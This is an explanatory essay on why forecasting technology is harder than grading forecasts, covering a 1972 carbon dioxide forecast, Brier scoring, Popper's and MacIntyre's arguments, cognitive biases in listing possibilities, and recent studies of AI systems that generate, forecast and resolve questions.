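# Why predicting technology is harder than grading predictions, and what this means for AI forecasts

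## What forecasting and grading each involve

Technology forecasting means predicting what people will build, how well it will work and what effects it will have, ideally with a date and a probability. Many such forecasts are now about artificial intelligence. The most widely discussed are AI timelines, in which experts estimate the year when machines will reach some level of ability. Once a forecast's date has passed, somebody can grade it by comparing it with what happened. Grading is often the easier job. How much easier depends on what each job involves, which is clearer in an old forecast than in a recent one.

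### A forecast from 1972

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues, forecast in a chart caption that carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, would reach 380 parts per million (ppm) by the year 2000. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, lists this among the old forecasts precise enough to mark right or wrong.

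A grader who knows nothing about oceans or oil can check this forecast in a minute by looking up one number. NOAA (2024), the US agency that publishes the Mauna Loa record, gives an annual mean of 369.71 ppm for 2000, with an uncertainty of 0.12, so the forecast was too high. The annual mean was 379.98 in 2005 and passed 380 in 2006. NOAA occasionally revises old values when it recalibrates its reference gases, but those changes are usually minor, and the forecast missed by 10 ppm.

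Making the forecast was harder than grading it. Lester Machta, a NOAA meteorologist, produced the figure and presented it at a symposium in Sweden in August 1971. He explained a revised version the following May in *Prediction of CO₂ in the Atmosphere*. He first had to estimate how much coal, oil and gas the world would burn. He took United Nations figures up to 1968, then assumed that emissions would grow by 4% a year through 1979 and by 3.5% a year through 1999, roughly tripling overall. He was also assuming that the world would keep relying on fossil fuels, since a switch to nuclear power would eventually stop the rise in CO₂, as *The Limits to Growth* pointed out.

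Next he had to work out where the gas would go. His model moved carbon between the upper and lower atmosphere, the surface and deep ocean, and living things on land and at sea. To estimate how fast the ocean absorbs carbon dioxide, he used the radioactive carbon that nuclear bomb tests had put into the air, adjusting the rate by trial and error until the model matched the decline of that carbon after 1963. Changing the uncertain parts of the model generally changed the forecast for 2000 by no more than 10 ppm either way. Machta did not find this very reassuring, because in all these variations he had assumed that the oceans and the biosphere would go on behaving as they had in the 1950s and 1960s. Yet the share of emissions that stayed in the air had dipped below 40% in the mid-1960s and then climbed to well over 60% in the years just before he wrote.

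Other estimates differed. Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, quotes a 1972 paper by Sawyer that reported estimates of about 400 ppm from Bolin and 375 ppm from a then-recent conference. Machta revised his own estimate to about 385 ppm after finding programming errors in his first model, but the revision was less accurate than the original.

| Forecast for the year 2000 | ppm | Error |
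|---|---|---|
| Bolin | 400 | 30 too high |
| Machta, revised | 385 | 15 too high |
| *The Limits to Growth* | 380 | 10 too high |
| 1971 conference | 375 | 5 too high |
| Straight line, 1.5 ppm a year from 1972 | 369.5 | under 1 too low |

The last row is a baseline, a simple forecast against which to measure the experts' skill. The 1972 caption gave the current rise as about 1.5 ppm a year. Adding that amount each year to the 1972 mean of 327.46 ppm would have beaten every expert in the table. This one success doesn't show that a straight line is a good method, because the rise later sped up, and the same line extended to 2023 falls 17 ppm short of the measured 421. But the baseline still affects how the forecasts should be graded. A forecast of 380 was within 3% of the measured value, but most of those 380 parts were already in the air in 1972. Only the increase needed forecasting, and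 380 overstated it by about a quarter. According to Muehlhauser, no comparison with a baseline is available for most old long-range forecasts.

### From idea to score

A forecast that can be graded properly goes through six steps. The forecaster thinks of a possible event, words it, and gives it a probability. Anyone who wants to learn from the result then has to wait until the forecast's date. After that, the grader resolves the forecast, which means deciding whether the event happened, and scores the probability against that answer.

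The caption of the 1972 forecast gave no probability, so a grader can mark the forecast wrong but cannot tell whether its makers were overconfident. Being wrong at 95% confidence is much stronger evidence of overconfidence than being wrong at 55%. Muehlhauser found that most of the long-range exercises he examined also lacked probabilities. Forecasters who mentioned confidence at all tended to use words such as "possibly" or "likely", which different readers take to mean very different odds.

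A well-worded forecast needs resolution criteria, which are rules for what counts as the event happening and which source will be used to check. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and prefers a question about the country's score in a named annual report on political freedom. For the carbon dioxide forecast, a suitable criterion would be that NOAA's annual mean for Mauna Loa reaches 380 ppm in any year through 2000. Sometimes the criteria fail, for instance because the named source stops publishing, and the platform has to annul, or cancel, the question because nobody can settle it fairly.

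Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, ran the whole sequence at scale with AI agents that search the web. The agents drafted 14,073 rough questions from 2,500 texts, of which 2,000 were news articles and the rest were revenue forecasts for large companies. Other agents rewrote each question with precise criteria, and a further set checked the results for ambiguity, quality and whether anyone could resolve them. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine. Web-searching agents gathered evidence on each question in late October 2025. AI models used that evidence to assign probabilities, with different models forecasting on different dates. The last of the questions came due at the end of December, and the team resolved them in January. An expert who carefully resolved 100 of them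 by hand, with some AI assistance, took an average of 13 minutes per question.

The same person sometimes both forecasts and grades. On a public platform, the question's writer has usually already thought of the question and worded it, so competitors supply only the probability, and Metaculus itself decides the final resolution. A good record on such a platform is therefore evidence of skill at assigning probabilities, which is one of the forecaster's three steps. At Open Philanthropy, by contrast, the organization reported that the staff member who made a prediction about a grant typically scored it too.

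### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

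Why square the gap? A simpler rule would award the forecaster whatever probability they had given to the correct outcome, with high scores winning. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses this rule to show what can go wrong. Take a forecaster who believes that an event is 70% likely. Saying so earns, on average, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Claiming to be certain earns 0.70, so the rule pays people to exaggerate. Under the Brier score the honest answer has an expected score of 0.21 and the claim of certainty 0.30, which is worse. In general, if the forecaster believes the chance is $p$ and states $q$, the expected score is

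$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster controls only the term $(q-p)^2$, which is zero when the stated probability equals the believed one. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Weather forecasters had learned to game their scoring systems, sometimes predicting something other than what they expected. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the squared score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to remove the temptation to do this. His version adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. He worked through ten actual forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. They scored 0.19, while a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another and said 30% each time would have scored 0.42.

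Brier also compared the stated probabilities with how often rain fell. Forecasters are well calibrated when the two agree, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. In his series of 85 forecasts, rain fell only half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. They were overconfident, and they could see from the comparison which way to adjust.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful, though. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Bosse and colleagues therefore split the Brier score into calibration error, minus the forecaster's ability to distinguish events that happen from events that don't, plus a term that depends only on how often such events occur. About 29% of their questions resolved "yes", so forecasting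 29% every time would have scored about 0.207. The best AI model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134. Its calibration error was small, at 0.013, and its advantage over the constant forecast came from distinguishing the events that happened from those that didn't.

### Three tasks that people call judging a prediction

This arithmetic requires an answer of 1 or 0. Much of what people call judging a prediction is done without such an answer, and even if judging is easier than forecasting in one task, it may not be in another.

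The claim is strongest when the grader checks a precise statement against a known outcome. The measured 369.71 ppm already reflects the effect of every power station, recession and change in ocean uptake between 1972 and 2000, so the grader does not have to estimate any of them. Bosse and colleagues make the related claim that checking output is substantially easier than producing it. Their checking agents, however, assessed the quality of draft questions whose answers nobody yet knew, so they could not use hindsight.

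Grading a vague forecast requires interpreting it after the fact. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Before using accuracy records to grade it, the grader has to decide, decades later, how accurate "reliable" is. The grader also already knows the outcome, which leaves room for hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known outcome more foreseeable than it was. Whether grading vague forecasts is still easier than forecasting needs testing.

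Assessing a forecast before its date is more like forecasting than grading. A reader in 1972 who wondered whether to believe Machta's figure of 380 ppm had no measurement to look up but did have some evidence. Rival estimates ran from 375 to 400 ppm. In the discussion after his May 1972 talk, Machta mentioned that his model produced a rise of 12 ppm between 1958 and 1970, while the instruments at Mauna Loa had recorded 9. An alert listener might have lowered the forecast, and would have been right to. Deciding how far to lower it would have required a view on fuel use and ocean uptake up to the end of the century, which is most of what Machta had needed. The listener was spared only thinking of the question and wording it. People who assess AI timelines today are mostly in the same position.

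## Why it is hard to think of the right future

Instruments were already measuring carbon dioxide when Lester Machta predicted its level in 2000, so anyone could have asked how high it would be. But many of the changes that technology brings have no name beforehand, and a forecaster cannot write a question about something that nobody has thought of. Two philosophers, Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre, have argued that some of the future is logically impossible to predict. Their arguments apply to less of the future than they seem to, but psychologists have found that people also overlook possibilities they could have listed.

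### Popper's argument and the wheel

Popper, a philosopher of science, wanted to refute what he called historicism, the belief that laws of history let people predict its next stages. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he gave an argument in five steps, which the blog post Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out. The first three do most of the work:

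1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

From these steps Popper concluded that no scientific theory of history can support predictions, and that historicism therefore fails. He found the second step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the trends in population and resources. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and managing land.

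Popper admitted that this was not yet a logical proof, but said he had worked one out elsewhere. He said it showed that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict what it will come to know.

The moral philosopher MacIntyre retold one of Popper's examples in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then stops in dismay, realizing that nobody is going to invent the wheel now because they have just invented it by describing it. MacIntyre argued that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that for a radically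 new concept, saying what it is amounts to inventing it.

He needed the word "radically" because people had imagined flying machines long before anyone built one. MacIntyre replied that a flying machine only combines two familiar ideas, a bird and a machine, so it was never radically new. He also thought people might be able to explain a discovery afterwards even when nobody could have predicted it. If so, a historian can explain the wheel using a concept the Stone Age forecaster lacked, and a grader has the same advantage.

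### Naming a goal without knowing the method

Suppose the Stone Age forecaster had said that within ten years four people would be able to move a load that now takes eight. The forecaster could say this without thinking of the wheel, because the forecast gives only a measure of performance, a level and a date. A grader could settle it by counting people. Forecasts of cost work the same way, and so do forecasts of when somebody will reach a goal that already has a name. One such goal is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the stage at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An expert can give a median year for HLMI without any idea of how to build it.

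Popper said that his argument still allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, like those economists make. It ruled out predicting history only as far as the growth of knowledge affects it. The price of a solar panel in twenty years depends on things that engineers have yet to learn, so on a strict reading nobody can predict it. But a forecaster can give a 70% chance that the price will halve without claiming to know what the engineers will learn, because the probability covers many possible discoveries, including some that the forecaster could not describe.

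Such forecasts often rest on trends. Popper accepted that trends are real and useful, but he argued that a trend needs explaining and is no basis for an unconditional prediction. For example, the straight line for carbon dioxide worked well for 2000 but badly for 2023.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives a more direct reply, accusing Popper of winning by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, nobody can have any of it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. That doesn't show that the exam contains such a question. The article says the future probably does hold surprises, but that this is a matter of evidence. It also mentions a milder reply, that people can sometimes foresee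 the general idea without the details, as when some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set.

The objection that Popper's conclusion follows only from how he defines his terms defeats his claim to have settled the matter by logic. But it doesn't help a forecaster much, because the evidence that surprises happen is overwhelming.

MacIntyre's second argument was that no one could ever write a computer program to predict which unproved formulas in some field mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. He relied on the logician Alonzo Church's proof that no general procedure can separate the provable formulas from the rest. But Church's result concerns a procedure that gets every formula right, and MacIntyre's program had to pick out only some of them. A program can often do that, and a forecaster who gives probabilities doesn't have to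 be right about every one.

His own example weakens the case further. He wrote that nobody could rationally have predicted the proof by Alan Turing that underlies much of modern computing, so nobody could have predicted the computing that depended on it. But David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had published the question in 1928, asking for a procedure to decide whether any given logical formula is valid. A mathematician at the time could sensibly have put a probability on somebody settling it within ten years, and Church and Turing both settled it in 1936. However, nobody had a name for the machine that Turing imagined along the way, which turned out to matter far more than the answer.

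Other philosophers have disputed how much MacIntyre's reasoning covers. In an earlier paper, *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), he had argued that social science can never give scientific explanations, because its subject matter lacks the right kind of predictability. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position outright. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of it but attributed the unpredictability to self-interpretation, meaning that how people understand what they are doing is part of what the event is. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995) cites a 1975 essay in which Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger defended social prediction by asking which type of future knowledge is at issue.

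Nobody can forecast a new concept in detail, but people can forecast the performance, cost or date of something they can already describe. The boundary between the two is blurry because, in hindsight, almost any invention looks like a combination of older ones. The wheel could be described as a log roller fixed to a sledge, and MacIntyre gave no test for deciding which inventions involve a new concept. A correct forecast of performance or cost can also miss what people will use the technology for. In 1957 somebody could have correctly forecast that sending a page of text across the Atlantic would become very cheap without imagining a search engine or the businesses that would depend on one.

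### What people leave off a list

Most forecasting failures can be explained without a radically new concept. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Their tree listed reasons why a car won't start. It had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

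Other participants saw the same tree without three of its named branches. Anyone who noticed they were missing should have moved their share into "all other problems". The table's middle column is the total that the first group gave to those three branches and to "all other problems".

| Branches missing from the tree | Share due to "all other problems" | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
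| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 61% | 23% |

People moved about a sixth of the missing share in one case and a little over a quarter in the other. They spread the rest over the branches in front of them. Experienced mechanics, who knew that cars have ignition systems, made the same kind of mistake. Some participants may have trusted the experimenters to list whatever was important, which would be reasonable with someone else's diagram, but a forecaster working from their own list has no such reason to assume it is complete.

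Charles Gettys and Stanley Fisher concluded in *Hypothesis Plausibility and Hypothesis Generation* (1979) that people look for new explanations mainly when the evidence makes their current ones seem implausible, and keep a new one only if it can compete with those they already have. This saves effort in diagnosis, where one cause is usually to blame and the strongest candidate is a good place to start. It works badly in forecasting, because many weak possibilities can add up to a large chance. Suppose that one route to an invention has a 30% chance of working and nine others have 5% each, all independent. The chance that at least one route works is 56%, but a forecaster who drops the nine weaker routes will say 30%.

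Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such judgments in 1994, called support theory. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some support, written $s$, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of $A$ as against its alternative $B$ is

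$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

Now let $A$ be a broad category that consists of two separate possibilities, $A_1$ and $A_2$. The theory says that

$$s(A) \le s(A_1 \text{ or } A_2) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

Mentioning a category's parts gives it at least as much support as naming the category alone, and judging each part separately can add more. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking, and suggested that it works because naming a part can remind people of something they had forgotten and makes what they did remember more vivid. If a category has a support of 6 and its alternative has 4, people will judge the category 60% likely. If unpacking raises the 6 to 9, the judgment rises to 69%, although nobody has learned anything about the world.

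In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Their average estimate was 58%, but when they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%. The true figure was above 90%, so unpacking the category helped. But the students also put unnatural causes at 32%, and their separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. The true figure was under 10%, so unpacking made that estimate much worse. Listing more possibilities helps a forecaster avoid forgetting some, but it raises the total even when the total is already too high.

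### Ten routes to one invention

The cost of a short list is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there are ten ways to build some machine by a given date, each with a 10% chance of working and all independent of one another. The machine fails to appear only if every one of them fails:

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

A forecaster who has thought of three of the ten routes, and judges those three perfectly, calculates $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$. The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast is still 38 percentage points too low. This error adds about 0.14 to the expected Brier score, which would be about 0.23 for a forecaster who knew all ten routes.

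The grader doesn't need the list, because even if someone builds the machine by a seventh route that no forecaster had considered, the grader only has to recognise that it works.

In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the same argument from history. Gwern points out that people have found many ways to fly, including hot air, propellers, jets and rockets, most of which look nothing like a bird. A critic who told the Wright brothers that their methods would never reproduce bird flight would have been correct, but wrong to conclude that humans could not fly. The Manhattan Project simultaneously pursued several ways of producing material for a bomb, each of them very difficult, because only one had to succeed. Leaving out possible routes always lowers the estimated chance of success, so a critic who shows that one design will fail has said little about whether the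 goal is achievable.

Real routes are rarely independent, though. Imagine that all ten need the same lightweight battery, which has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and that each route then has a 20% chance of working. Each still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.8^{10}) \approx 0.45$$

and the forecaster with three routes in mind would say 24%. The short list still does harm, but about half as much. Gwern discusses a real contrast of this kind in genetics. Breeding embryos over many generations in the laboratory depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back, and there is probably only one effective way to do that. Writing a whole genome from scratch can use any of several chemical methods, so Gwern expects it to arrive first, despite its later start.

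### Stories that feel likelier than they are

Forecasters can also make the opposite error and give too much probability to a future they can picture clearly. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion.

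Support theory also explains this. "A suspension of relations" brings few causes to mind, and the invasion supplies one. Similarly, a technology scenario in which a laboratory solves one problem, a company raises the money and a regulator gives way explains how the future might come about, and each new detail makes it easier to believe. But if a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is only $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

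A forecaster can make both mistakes at once, giving 50% to a favourite scenario that deserves 33% and almost nothing to the scenarios that nobody wrote down. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects the first mistake but, done carelessly, makes the second worse. The product is the probability of one particular story, and it equals the probability of reaching the goal only if the goal requires every step. Gwern's example is cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. A sceptic might multiply a 10% chance of dying in a hospital by a 10% chance of prompt freezing, then by a 10% chance that the company survives, and so on down to almost zero. But people who die elsewhere can also be frozen, and the bodies can stay frozen even if the company goes bankrupt. Gwern accepts that some obstacles do block every route, such as a law of physics that makes the goal impossible.

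### The right idea at the wrong time

Even a forecaster who names the right technology still has to say when it will arrive. Apple's Newton, a handheld computer of the 1990s, was a sound idea that came too early. *Not even wrong*, by the technology analyst Evans, groups it with the virtual-reality headsets of the same period and notes that anyone who expected computer chips to keep improving could have predicted that both would become useful one day. For the people building them, that forecast meant they should work on something else for twenty years. Scoring rules also penalize bad timing. Someone in 1993 who gave an 80% chance that most American adults would carry a pocket computer by 2003 would have received a Brier score of 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, even though most American adults did carry one by about 2013.

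Some early machines have a visible path to improvement and others don't. The Wright brothers' aircraft managed about 200 metres, but nothing in principle stopped it from getting better, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years later. The Bell Rocket Belt, which carried a person for 21 seconds, burned almost a litre of fuel every second. To fly for half an hour, the pilot would have had to carry nearly two tonnes of fuel on their back. Evans says people knew this in 1962, so the judgment doesn't depend on hindsight.

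Often one missing part decides the date. The inventor Hiram Maxim wrote that by the late nineteenth century he had solved everything about flight except the engine, because he could not get enough power from a steam engine for its weight. The internal combustion engine then changed the calculation. A route is ready only when its slowest part is ready, and the goal arrives with whichever route is ready first:

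$$T_{\text{goal}} = \min_{\text{routes}} \; \max_{\text{parts of the route}} \; T_{\text{part}}$$

Suppose one route to a goal needs parts that will be ready in 2030, 2034 and 2041, and another needs parts that will be ready in 2033 and 2036. People will reach the goal in 2036, by the second route. A forecaster who overlooks that route will say 2041, which is too late. One who sees the route but overlooks its slower part will say 2033, which is too early. Forgetting alternatives makes forecasts too pessimistic and forgetting obstacles makes them too optimistic, and a forecaster who has made one of these mistakes usually can't tell which. Evans thought that self-driving cars might be an example of a forgotten obstacle, with the last 10% of the problem taking 90% of the effort. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, years after many of the dates their makers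 had announced. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. AI reached particular scores on a mathematics test sooner than they expected, even though they could read the test themselves.

Adoption is also hard to predict. Evans asks who would use a thing even if it became very cheap and very good, and what habits would have to change first. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought adoption gave reason for hope about prediction. In *Historical Laws*, his 1959 review of Popper's book, he argued that knowledge shapes history only once a society accepts it, and that acceptance depends on the society's needs and capabilities, which people can observe in advance. Needs are a reasonable guide when a new product does an old job more cheaply, but a poor one when people learn what a device is for only by owning it. A survey from 1993, for example, could not have measured the demand for something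 to look at in every spare minute. Taylor's point about self-interpretation applies to such cases.

Adoption also depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. MacIntyre counted these decisions as a separate source of unpredictability, and competition as another, since rivals try to guess each other's moves while hiding their own. Machta's assumption about nuclear power was a guess about such a decision. People who read a forecast may also act on it. McDonough observes that capitalists could read Marx, learn where he expected their system to break, and repair it.

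A forecast that a technology will be widely used therefore depends on more conditions than a forecast that it will be invented. Take the machine with ten independent routes and a 65% chance of existing by the date. If it then has a 60% chance of being cheap enough, and a cheap machine has a 50% chance of being widely adopted in time, the chance of wide use by the date is just under 20%. Multiplying is correct here because wide use requires all three steps.

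## Why checking a settled prediction is easier, and what it still costs

Someone who grades a forecast about a new machine has two advantages over the forecaster. The grader knows whether anyone built the machine. The grader also only has to recognise a design that works, while the forecaster had to search for one.

Someone checking a prediction can have more information than the predictor or less work to do, and simple cases separate these two advantages. Both possible results of a coin toss are obvious beforehand, so a person who looks at the coin afterwards has only the advantage of information. In a sudoku, the solver and checker see the same printed numbers, but the checker finishes first because confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit is less work than filling them in.

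Grading a prediction may be easy because the grader knows the outcome, or because checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Before a forecast's date, nobody knows the outcome, and at most some of the second advantage remains. It therefore matters which advantage makes grading easy.

### What knowing the answer is worth

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained language models on forecasting questions without a list of answers to choose from, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Before training, a model with 8 billion parameters named the right answer about 19% of the time. During training, a model half that size graded the answers. It was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the forecaster's answer meant the same thing, for instance whether "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey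 Everest Hinton" are the same person. When the researchers checked by hand, at least 95% of the grades were right.

Knowing the outcome is such a large advantage that researchers work hard to keep it from forecasters. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, had AI agents forecast events that had already happened, using only what anyone could have read before July 1, 2026. The agents could search the live web, but another model first read every page and withheld any that contained later information or that it could not date. In the runs that relied on web search alone, it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. With both the screened web and an archive of older pages to search, the best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of someone who always says 50%, giving it a Brier score of about 0.17. A single unscreened news report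 could have given away the answer to any of these questions. For the same reason, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) leaves out every forecast that its agents finished after the submission deadline.

### The comparison with P and NP

Checking an answer can be easier than finding one, and computer scientists study this difference on its own. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given such a group, a computer can quickly confirm it by looking up all 44,850 pairs of people. But even among 1,000 users there are more than $10^{263}$ ways to choose 300, and nobody knows a method for finding the group that is significantly faster than trying them all.

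NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. P is the class of problems that a computer can quickly solve from scratch. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one has proved whether the two classes are the same. Fortnow believes they differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In November 2026, AI systems proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. He considers this a major result but thinks the original question is still out of reach. Inference's *When Existence Is Inefficient* extends the intuition that finding is harder than checking to scientific theories and engineering designs, which are often hard to discover and easier to test. That intuition is still unproved as a general rule.

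Checking can be easy even when the thing to check is enormous. One proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Fortnow hasn't read it and is content to rely on the computer.

Unlike a proof or a list of 300 friends, a forecast doesn't come with everything needed to check it. Readers in 1972 could have checked Machta's arithmetic, but they couldn't have known whether his figure for carbon dioxide was right until a measurement 28 years later.

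Once the date arrives, the evidence the forecaster lacked is available, and the grader can determine whether the event happened. But that one outcome doesn't show whether a forecast of 70% gave the right probability. Bosse and colleagues point out that each question supplies only one yes or no, so judging probabilities takes many questions.

The comparison with NP does carry over in one less obvious way, because "yes" is often easier to prove than "no" in forecasting too. In NP, nobody knows a short proof that would work in general for showing that no group of 300 mutual friends exists. Similarly, a video of a rocket lifting off settles that it flew, but there may be no document showing that an obscure office did not issue a tender. The absence of news is enough to settle "no" for prominent events, such as an American attack on Greenland, because everyone would have heard about them, but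 it isn't enough for minor ones. "No" was the answer to about 71% of the questions in Bosse and colleagues' study.

### The work that makes grading cheap

Grading a forecast takes minutes because someone has done a lot of work before the forecast is made. For example, the system from Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that develops AI research and forecasting tools, cut 14,073 draft questions down to 1,499.

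The agents that drafted the questions had to search the web first. In earlier trials without searching, models wrote questions that sounded sensible but whose answers were already clear, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when its operators had postponed it to 2026. The models also invented sources for settling the questions.

The agents that rewrote the drafts had instructions to define every important term and to rely only on a source that would certainly exist on December 31. The instructions also said that a person should be able to find and verify the answer within about ten minutes. To make this possible, they recommended replacing a broad event with a narrower sign of it. For example, instead of asking whether China and Taiwan would go to war, an agent could ask whether either would fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile"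 is much easier to define than "war".

The checking agents then graded each question on whether more research would lead to a better forecast, whether ten people who read the question and the source would agree on the answer, and whether an AI agent could find the answer by itself. A question needed the top grade on all three. Another agent made a quick forecast to catch questions with obvious answers, but it found so few that the team kept them.

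The checking agents, whose only advantage was search, did well but not perfectly. Outside experts rated 149 of the generated questions and accepted about three-quarters. They called 17% trivial or uninteresting and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The 13-minute average for a careful human resolution therefore applies to questions that the system had designed and selected for easy checking, and some still took up to 55 minutes. At that average, one person would need about 325 hours to resolve the whole set. The questions also lean towards current affairs because most started from news articles. Only about 4% concern commercial spaceflight, the one technological field among the study's twelve topics, so the study is weak evidence about how long it takes to grade a technology forecast.

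### From October to January

In mid-January 2026, three agents using Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question. Two had identical instructions and the third had different ones. The three disagreed on 131 questions, and for those an agent using another model, Opus 4.5, acted as a tiebreaker. The system resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled 5.

The table puts forecasting and resolving on one scale by treating each of the resolver's answers as a forecast made with complete certainty. The resolver's score covers the questions that a human expert also resolved, except the three that the expert would have annulled.

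| Who answered | Evidence from | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast of 29% | None | 0.207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | October | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October | 0.165 |
| GPT-5 Mini | October | 0.155 |
| GPT-5 | October | 0.149 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | October | 0.134 |
| Automated resolver | January | about 0.02 |

Gemini 3 Pro was both the best forecaster and the main resolver, so most of the gap between the last two rows comes from having the outcome. On a sample of 500 questions, the team had agents break each question into smaller ones and forecast those first. This improved Gemini 3 Pro's score by 0.009, from 0.141 to 0.132, while waiting until January improved it by more than 0.11.

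The forecasting models also overestimated how likely events were. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. Many questions were about whether a large institution would do something within three months of announcing it, and the answer was almost always no.

### What the resolver got wrong

The expert who resolved 100 questions by hand found four mistakes in the automated answers. One was a yes that should have been a no, and one was the reverse. The other two were yes-or-no answers to questions that the system should have annulled. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions needed annulling, and the system annulled one of them.

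To turn these counts into rates, Bosse and colleagues started from the assumption that every possible rate was equally likely. After finding $k$ cases among $n$ questions, the expected rate is then

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This gives an error rate of 5/102, or 4.9%, and an annulment rate of 4/102, or 3.9%. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8%. The team concludes that its system matches or beats human question writers, but the plausible range for the system's annulment rate, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus figure. The system's questions were also open for only about three months, while many Metaculus questions stay open for years, which gives their sources more time to disappear.

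The three questions that needed to be annulled all lacked data. Two relied on sources that had never published the required figures, which the checking agents should have noticed. The third became impossible to grade because a US government shutdown stopped the data collection. Another question in the set was about whether such a shutdown would happen.

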